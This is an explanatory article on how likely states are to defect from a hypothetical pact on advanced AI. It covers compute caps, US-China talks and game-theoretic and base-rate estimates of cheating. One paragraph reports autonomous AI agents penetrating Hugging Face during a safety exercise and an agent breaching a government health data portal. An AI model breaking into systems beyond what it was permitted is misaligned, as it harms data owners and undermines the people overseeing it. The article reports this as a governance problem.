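# Which states would defect from a pact on advanced AI, and how defection probabilities are estimated

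## What would count as defecting from an AI pact?

An AI pact is an agreement between states that limits, paces or opens to inspection the development or military use of advanced artificial intelligence. A state defects when it breaks the obligations it accepted, openly or in secret. People who propose such pacts fear that a race between companies and governments will produce systems nobody can control or give one country a decisive lead. The obvious doubt is whether other states would comply. As of December 2026, the United States, China and Russia have accepted no binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so every probability of defection concerns a hypothetical agreement.

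A cap on the size of training runs is the clearest example of what a state might promise. Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that adjust the model to its data. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is low enough that some existing models exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Suppose a pact's central clause reads: "No party shall train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so."

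### Five behaviours under one cap

A state that never signs is a non-party, so it breaks no promise by training at 10²⁵ FLOP. It can still undermine the pact. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that under a US-China agreement without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose keeping AI chips and chipmaking equipment from non-parties, and offering security and access to computing to states that sign.

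A party may also withdraw lawfully. Suppose the pact allows withdrawal on six months' notice, and a government gives notice, waits six months and then starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It has not broken the pact. Its rivals have had half a year to prepare, but they may still be in as much danger as if it had cheated. An analyst who only wants to know whether the cap will still hold in 2035 may reasonably count withdrawal along with breach, but has to say so, because the factors that lead to a lawful exit (a change of government, an unrelated dispute, whatever exit conditions the parties agreed) do not necessarily lead to cheating.

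In an open breach, the government stays in the pact but exceeds the cap without hiding it, perhaps claiming that a rival did so first. Inspectors add little here because everybody already knows about the violation. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for catching secret projects would not prevent an overt violation. To prevent one, they rely on diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

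In a covert violation, the government claims to comply but hides the run, say in an undeclared data centre. Its likelihood depends heavily on verification, the means by which parties check one another, such as inspections, chip accounting and intelligence. A government that expects discovery within weeks has much less reason to try. A violation, whether open or hidden, becomes a breakout when the state is rushing for a decisive capability before the others can respond. A laboratory that edges over the cap to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to finish a project has also committed a violation, but a single probability covering both this and a breakout is of little use to a defence ministry.

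A private firm might also train a model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without its government's orders and perhaps without its knowledge. The second half of the imagined clause makes the state answerable for the firm, so the state would have broken the pact without deciding to. If the pact said only that no party shall train such a model, the state would have complied. Governments have already had some experience of this problem. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would both first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents. Theories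 about what a state wants are of little help in predicting this kind of failure, which depends on domestic law and administrative competence. They become relevant again if the government privately encouraged the run and then professed surprise. That would be a covert violation, though from abroad it may look identical to a firm acting on its own.

Only open breach and covert violation are always defection in the strict sense. A company's run joins them if the pact's wording says so.

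### Two proposed pacts

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The halt might last decades, until researchers could show a record of solving the safety problems. The MIRI team concedes that the political will for this does not exist,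 and offers a staged version that begins with transparency measures. It also foresees leaders having to weigh the risk that somebody else's secret project succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The planners assume that a cheating country could hide a small share of the chips. Companies keep training models up to a shared capability limit, which both governments raise at the same rate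 and hold in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The planners designed the deal to survive even if one partner cheats as much as it can. They also stipulated that the United States makes only good decisions while every other country follows its incentives, so the scenario provides no evidence on whether the United States would keep its side of the deal.

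A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would violate the MIRI draft whenever it took place. Under Plan A, the same run might be a breach in 2030 but lawful in 2034. The verdict would depend on how capable the resulting model was judged to be, which is harder to settle than how many operations the run used.

### What a defection probability has to specify

An estimate of how likely China is to defect from "an AI pact" cannot be right or wrong unless it specifies the agreement, the actions that would count as defection, and the deadline.

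A state could comply with a numerical cap on training compute and still build a model of a kind the pact meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes ten times the cap today would fit under it in a little over two years. The draft restricts research for this reason. "China exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP" and "China builds a model of a kind the pact meant to prevent" are therefore different events with different probabilities.

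The probability that a state defects depends on the time span. Suppose a party to a hypothetical pact has a 5% chance of defecting in each year, independently of the years before. The chance that it goes ten years without defecting is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that it defects at least once is about 40%. In general, the chance of at least one defection in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the annual chance. Adding the ten annual chances gives 50%, which is too high because it counts histories with defections in several years more than once. The table applies the formula to invented annual rates.

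| Annual chance of defection | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

Two analysts can therefore quote 5% and 79% and still agree, if the first figure is the annual risk and the second is the cumulative risk. Similarly, a deal that will probably collapse eventually may have a low risk of collapse in any one year. Alexander writes that if the parties to Plan A delayed for fifty years, their agreement would probably collapse. For this hypothetical deal, an annual risk of only 1.4% would make that true. These calculations assume a constant rate for simplicity. The real rate might rise as better algorithms make small hidden data centres more useful, or fall once inspectors have settled in, in which case each year needs its own estimate.

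The last element is the condition that a pact was signed. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, here the chance that a state breaks the cap given that it accepted the cap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of the great powers signing such a pact by 2030 and, if they do, a 40% chance that one of them breaks it in the following decade. The chance of both the signing and the breach is then 4%. A newspaper could report either 4% or 40% as "the risk of defection".

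Assuming that a pact has been signed also changes how likely defection looks. Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If both had signed, something would presumably have frightened them, and frightened governments have more reason to comply than today's do. The estimated probability of defection should therefore be lower than present behaviour suggests. But a government might also sign because it had noticed that cheating would be easy, which would raise the estimate. Which effect is larger depends on how strict the inspections are, so a useful forecast includes the inspection terms.

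Analysts often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. That rate depends on which of the five behaviours they count. Alexander gives two precedents for a deal falling apart. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, he says, barely lasted two years. Anyone counting agreements that failed to endure would score two out of two. Anyone counting covert violations could not score either case from those facts, because the suspension was public and letting a treaty expire breaks no promise. A base rate also needs a time span, since one breach per ten treaties implies a higher yearly risk if the treaties ran for three years than if they ran for thirty.

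### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have an AI dialogue, a plan for an AI incident channel and an oral understanding. Their trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue and held its first session there, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The next session was due by the end of November. Both governments announced the dialogue and the planned incident channel after President Xi Jinping's state visit that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. They match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese State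 Council writes "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term.

Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that the two sides would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the responsible government stayed silent for a week after such an attack, there would be no way to judge whether it had defected without an agreed threshold for notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

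Bessent's aims for the next round were modest too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The readout from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning armed forces. The leaders were able to agree on written language about nuclear war. On the same day, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed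 humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A swarm of drones that picks and strikes its own targets during an offensive a general approved that morning would breach the first wording but not the third, because a person launched the operation. The Chinese readout contains no specifically military promise to break. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*,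 a Czech news report, raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. It also mentions a narrower precedent, the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

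A breach needs a text that both sides read the same way, or at least some body or procedure to settle what it means. A written phrase alone is not enough. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Chinese and US governments both advertised a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their readouts and concluded that they meant different things by it.

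A fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year is expected at the December G20 summit in Miami. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a "pact" on common AI standards at the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027. But *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

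Until there is a text, a forecaster can only substitute an observable event, such as whether Washington publicly accuses Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen understanding before the end of 2027. That question would have a definite answer, but the answer would depend as much on the state of relations as on what either army had done, because governments accuse one another for many reasons and keep quiet about some violations to protect their sources.

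## When does cheating pay, and when is a pact worth signing anyway?

Governments break promises for many reasons, and the easiest to model is that they gain from it. Theorists assign each possible outcome a payoff, which is how much a government would value it, and work out which choice serves that government best. If two countries can each race towards more advanced AI or hold back, there are four possible outcomes, and a government's best choice depends heavily on how it ranks them. The pact in these models is always hypothetical, and the modellers choose the payoffs.

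### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

Suppose two rival governments each value racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race between both countries at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise does not help unless something punishes the side that breaks it, because each government would cheat even if it were certain that the other meant to comply.

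Now suppose a race might end in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. The payoff for mutual restraint is still 3, while the other payoffs shrink in proportion to the risk.

| Outcome for this government | No risk | 10% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
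| Both race | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At 10% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk passes 25%, racing alone is worth less than 3 and the ranking changes. In the last column, the government would rather hold back if its rival does, but would still rather race if its rival races, since 1.2 is better than 0.6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A government in a stag hunt does not want to cheat a partner that keeps the pact, but it may cheat if it fears the partner is about to.

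*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Advocates of an American race assume that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument but says it makes racing far more dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could overpower every army, it would be an extreme threat to them too. If they kept control, a handful of people could overpower their own country's institutions. A government that believed all this would race only if it expected its rival to race.

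In Katzke and Futerman's numerical illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing against a restrained rival is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*t* on average, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so restraint is better whenever *t* exceeds 1/9, about 11%. A government with these values should hold back even if it thinks the rival is 85% likely to be racing, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, arrive at the same game. They raise the value of neither side racing from 3 to 5, above the value of racing alone, because they judge that cooperation and deterrence would both limit the dangers of advanced AI.

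My table made one assumption that does a lot of work.

It gives a lone racer the same risk of catastrophe as two countries racing each other. A government might instead think that two hurried projects carry a 40% risk but that its own project, if it had no rival and didn't need to hurry, would carry only 10%. The payoffs are then 3.6 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1.2 for mutual racing, and 0.9 for holding back alone. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though this government fears a race as much as the one in the last column does. Whether it is tempted to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks a successful secret project would be.

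Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that is afraid of superintelligence might still build it. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it accepts the 10% risk.

### The 74% condition

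Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposal to add a secure processor to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used or block forbidden uses. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) report on the idea examines whether a pact that relied on such chips would hold once two powers had joined it.

They set the value of a kept pact at 1. A state that cheats starts a race as soon as the other side finds out, and the race ends in a catastrophe, a win for the rival or a win for the cheat. Aarne and Petrie give the first two outcomes a value of 0. Write *v* for the value of winning, *r* for the risk of catastrophe, and *q* for the chance that the cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is then worth *v* × (1 − *r*) × *q* on average, and the pact is stable as long as

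*v* × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1.

In the main example, the value of winning, *v*, is at most 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe, *r*, is at least 10%. At those limits, cheating pays only if the chance of winning, *q*, exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. A lower *v* or a higher *r* would raise this threshold, so cheating doesn't pay anywhere in that range if *q* is below 74%.

Aarne and Petrie chose these inputs by judgement. They base the 10% risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that countries negotiating such a pact would presumably be worried. They set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping what it has would put it near 1, while one that valued territory and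 resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10. This table uses other inputs and gives the chance of winning above which cheating is worthwhile.

| Value of winning | 5% catastrophe risk | 10% catastrophe risk | One-third catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 15% |

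Doubling the catastrophe risk from 5% to 10% hardly moves the threshold. Raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it from 74% to 56%, not far above the even chance that Aarne and Petrie expect a cheat to have if detection is fast. At a value of 3 and a 10% risk, cheating would have been worth trying even if inspectors caught it almost at once. The reassuring result therefore depends mainly on governments not valuing supremacy very highly. Judging how much Beijing and Moscow value it requires evidence about those governments.

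Cheating does not pay, even for a state that is certain to win, if *v* × (1 − *r*) is below 1, which means *r* must exceed 1 − 1/*v*. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give the condition as *r* > 1/*v*, which is the same only when *v* is 2. If the value of winning is 3, their formula would make the pact safe at any risk above 33%, but the risk has to exceed 67%. The 74% figure does not use the faulty formula and is correct.

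Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by machines, so defeat should be worth more than 0. If it is worth 0.3 and the other inputs stay the same, cheating is the better choice once the chance of winning passes 68%. They also note that the model treats every violation alike and assumes that the pact collapses as soon as anyone detects one, whereas real states would have to interpret a refused inspection or suspicious research.

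The same inequality applies to a leading state deciding whether to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning the race outside the pact, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, then the race is worth 1.08. That is slightly more than the pact's value of 1, so the state stays out. It would join if it put the risk above one in six, or if the laggard offered concessions that raised the pact's value above 1.08.

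Stronger enforcement can make successful cheating more rewarding. If chips only report violations, both sides keep plenty of usable computing power, so the victim can respond quickly and the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50%. Chips that block violations make cheating harder, but a state that got around the block would be racing a rival whose chips were still restricted, and its chance of winning could be much higher.

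### Why a pact may get harder to keep

Earlier models of technology races dealt mostly with safety. Katzke and Futerman cite *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in arguing that competition shifts resources from controlling AI to making it more capable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) worked out how much safety rival countries would choose, depending on what they knew about each other's capabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Gan, adds a pact that countries can refuse, pay to monitor, and secretly break.

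In Gan's main example a leader and a follower, six months behind, agree to pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. Each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at a further 4, which the two would share equally if neither broke out. Catastrophe has a 10% chance if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions produce four payoffs:

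- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- A country advances and the rival does not respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- A country waits while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma because a state does better by advancing whether the other holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or advances too (1.0 against 0.6). The prize of sole control outweighs a 20% risk of catastrophe. Other things equal, a lone advance would have to carry a risk above 34% before the game became a stag hunt. Gan's pact therefore needs monitoring.

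Suppose monitoring would produce an average of *m* findings per month against a secret project, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which the victim can still usefully react. If findings arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance that none arrives within the window is e^(−*mw*), so the chance of catching the project in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the victim catches the project in time, it restarts its own programme and both governments get 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2.

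A country complies if 2.5 is at least as good as this gamble. Compared with an open race, it gains 1.5 by complying and 2.2 by cheating if it escapes, so the chance of escape must be no higher than 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms, *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. The window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring that weak catches only about 32% of breakouts in time, but it still deters cheating because a country that is caught loses the 1.5 it would have gained by complying.

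That offers a defence ministry little reassurance. If a government tries to cheat anyway, because it miscalculates or values control more than Gan assumes, it succeeds about 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month, or six times as much monitoring.

The countries might not pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and a country signs only if its total monitoring cost is no more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint over a race. Monitoring therefore cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Even at that ceiling and with the full 12-month window, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. Deterrence requires *mw*, the monitoring rate times the window in months, to be at least 0.383, so the shortest workable window is 6.89 months. With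 a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pact is worth.

The window shrinks while both sides comply. Neither side trains better models during the pause, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts in month 24 begins at the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but with 16 times the computing power. Gan assumes diminishing returns to computing power, so the follower's own research runs only four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because at first most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and more chips do not make those ideas spread faster.

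| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1.0. The pact stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months, even though the follower is no closer to the leader than when they signed. Halving the monitoring costs keeps the pact worthwhile through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the costs rules the pact out from the start. At the original costs, the pact stops being worthwhile at month 10.9 if either computing power doubles every three months instead of six or the victim needs two months to restart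 its programme. The pause in Plan A would last five years, or 60 months.

The similarity of the two countries matters greatly. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No pact with that follower is supportable at the baseline monitoring cost, though one could begin at half that cost. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret project is ahead immediately, and how long the pact works depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The pact never works if a six-month lead is enough, but it works until month 12.4 if the lead must be twelve months.

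Gan also looks for terms that would prolong cooperation. Suppose the pact obliges both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check that they do. Mutual restraint becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which makes cheating relatively less attractive. In the example, this extends cooperation to month 25.5.

Fear of catastrophe makes a government less willing to cheat but also less willing to retaliate, so more danger does not always make a pact easier to sustain. Gan's payoffs use milder risks than the scenario behind the model, in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With that figure, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes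 a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the pact can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

Gan notes that none of these dates is a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan did not try to calibrate the values of survival and control, because there is no evidence to guide them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation can be sustained, so two governments could meet every condition for cooperation and still race. The model covers one round of decisions at a time and leaves out repeated renewal, which might make cooperation easier.

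Two simplifications in the example seem especially favourable to the pact. The first is that every finding is true and public, so nobody restarts a programme over a false alarm. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how imperfect observation of an adversary's actions can itself lead to conflict. The second is that the cost of monitoring covers only resources. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal secrets that weaken a country's defences. Whether inspectors could achieve even the example's modest detection rates depends on facts about chips, power supplies and spies.

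Gan also exaggerates the temptation to cheat by assuming that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the same simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months and then restarted would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains from breaking out only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### How much risk a signer should accept

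A government that intends to comply has a different problem from a would-be cheat, because it has to decide without knowing what the other side will do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the probability a state assigns to its counterpart preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. This leads to a simple rule for signing.

Suppose that staying out of the pact is worth 0, that a kept pact gains *B*, and that complying while the other side cheats loses *L*. If the other side defects with probability *p*, signing is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. This is positive when

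*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 3, the government should sign when the chance of defection is below 25%. If better preparation reduces the loss to 1, it should sign when the chance is below 50%. A 30% chance of defection therefore justifies refusing the pact only in the first case. The possibility that Beijing or Washington might cheat is not by itself a reason to stay out.

With Gan's payoffs, monitoring makes defection less likely, but it lowers the signer's payoff so much that the signer can accept less risk of defection. Without monitoring, the signer gains 1.5 over an open race if the pact holds and loses only 0.4 if the rival breaks out undetected, so the rule would allow a 79% chance of defection. But the rival then has every reason to defect. Enough monitoring to deter it lowers the signer's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause, whether or not the pact holds. The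 gain from a kept pact falls to 0.64, and the average loss if the rival cheats rises to 1.13, even allowing for the 32% chance of catching it in time. The highest acceptable chance of defection is then 36%. It falls to 17% by month 12 and to about 2.5% by month 18, just before the pact stops being worthwhile.

The gain from complying also depends on what the government would do otherwise. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses payoffs based on Kydd's model, in which a well-meaning state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other side, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates alone. Compared with having no pact, the state gains 2 by complying if the other side also complies (*B*) and loses 1 if the other side defects (*L*), so complying is better as long as the chance of defection is below 67%. But once the state has signed, it can also cheat,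 which would get it 1 if the other side complied. Complying with a faithful partner then gains it only 1 more than cheating, and the threshold drops to 50%. If the state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side will defect, its best option is to sign the pact and break it, although it would much prefer a pact that both sides kept.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes describe a two-round version in which the states first cooperate or defect over something smaller. In their version, a hostile state gets a payoff of 2 from exploiting the other side and 1 from mutual cooperation.

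Suppose each side gives the other a 20% chance of being well-meaning. The payoffs then imply that the stakes in the first round should be between 40% and 67% of those in the second. If they are lower, a hostile state will cooperate at first to exploit its partner later, and if they are higher, even a well-meaning state will not risk cooperating. Within that range, only a well-meaning state cooperates in the first round, so a state's behaviour reveals its intentions. Lower trust requires lower first-round stakes, but in theory a suitable level always exists.

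Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. The signals worked in the predicted direction, and cooperation was most successful at intermediate stakes, but it was much rarer than the theory predicted. Well-meaning pairs often ended up competing, even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and low initial trust made cooperation significantly harder. Laboratory subjects are not governments, but the result is a reason to doubt any estimate based on the assumption that two well-meaning powers will end up complying. It also suggests judging small first steps on AI by how much a government that planned to cheat would have to give up to take them. Such a government would give up very little by exchanging best practices for testing models, which Bessent hoped the next US-China talks would achieve, so its participation would be weak evidence of whether it would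 keep to a cap on training.

### From thresholds to probabilities

Using a threshold such as 74% or 25% to estimate the probability of what a state will do also requires estimating how likely each value of the inputs is.

Suppose an analyst applies Aarne and Petrie's inequality to one member of a hypothetical pact. She puts the catastrophe risk at 10% and the state's chance of winning after it cheats at 60%, so cheating is worthwhile if the state values winning at more than 1.85. She is unsure how much its leaders value winning, so she assigns a 50% chance to a value of 1.2, 30% to 1.5, and 20% to 3. Only the last value exceeds 1.85, so she concludes that there is a 20% chance that cheating is worthwhile.

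Her colleague agrees about the leaders but has less faith in the inspectors, and thinks the state's chance of winning is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. At 80%, the state gains by cheating for any value above 1.39, which now includes 1.5, so the probability of defection is 50%. Averaging the two cases gives 35%. The analysts use the same model, and their estimates differ by 15 percentage points only because they disagree about the inspectors.

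Both figures are also probabilities that a state would gain by cheating, which is not quite the same as the probability that it will cheat. Its leaders may overrate their chances and break a pact they would have done better to keep. They may also keep a pact they would have gained by breaking, because they misjudge the inspectors or think a promise should be kept. In a stag hunt, they may cheat a partner who never intended to cheat them.

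## How often have states broken security agreements?

Payoff models depend on guesses about what leaders value. An analyst who distrusts those guesses can instead start with the share of similar past agreements that a party broke, then adjust this base rate for the ways in which the new agreement differs. The great powers have never accepted a binding limit on frontier AI, so the cases must come from other kinds of agreement. The estimate can range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on which kind the analyst chooses.

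### Alliances in wartime

Much of the political science data on broken security agreements covers military alliances. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes two early statistical studies in which states honoured only 27% and 23% of their alliances. In both studies, an alliance counted as honoured if the state joined its ally's war, whatever the treaty required.

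*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared states' actions with their specific promises and found that they honoured 74.5% of the alliances whose terms applied to a war between 1816 and 1945. Some allies had promised only to consult each other or stay neutral, and others to fight only a particular enemy or in a particular region. SEATO, a later alliance for Southeast Asia, obliged the United States to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression, so American inaction when India attacked in 1971 did not breach that treaty. (A separate agreement between the United States and Pakistan did apply, as Storm notes.)

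Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) took the same approach but extended the period to 2003. Storm reports that it found states honoured 50% of all alliances and 41% of defence pacts. Her figures imply that states honoured about 36 of 59 defence pacts (61%) before 1945 and 6 of 43 (14%) afterwards. The two studies therefore differ mainly because one includes the wars after 1945. The mix of pact types also matters, because a state can honour a non-aggression pact by doing nothing.

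Storm's list of post-1945 cases counts each alliance that a war triggers separately, so the Six-Day War of 1967 accounts for six of its 44 entries (her text says 43). The Arab League accounts for seven, all of them violations. Using updated data, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but attributes the multilateral figure to a few closely related cases.

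In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, a state counts as joining a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so lesser help to an ally can be recorded as a violation. When China bombarded islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States supplied howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply boats and made plans for nuclear strikes. Its treaty with Taiwan said only that each party would "act to meet the common danger", but the dataset records a violation. The dataset has five American violations in all, the last of them in 1971. *How International Reputation Matters*, which scores countries for unreliability, lists the United States only once, for 1980, so the two counts have no case in common.

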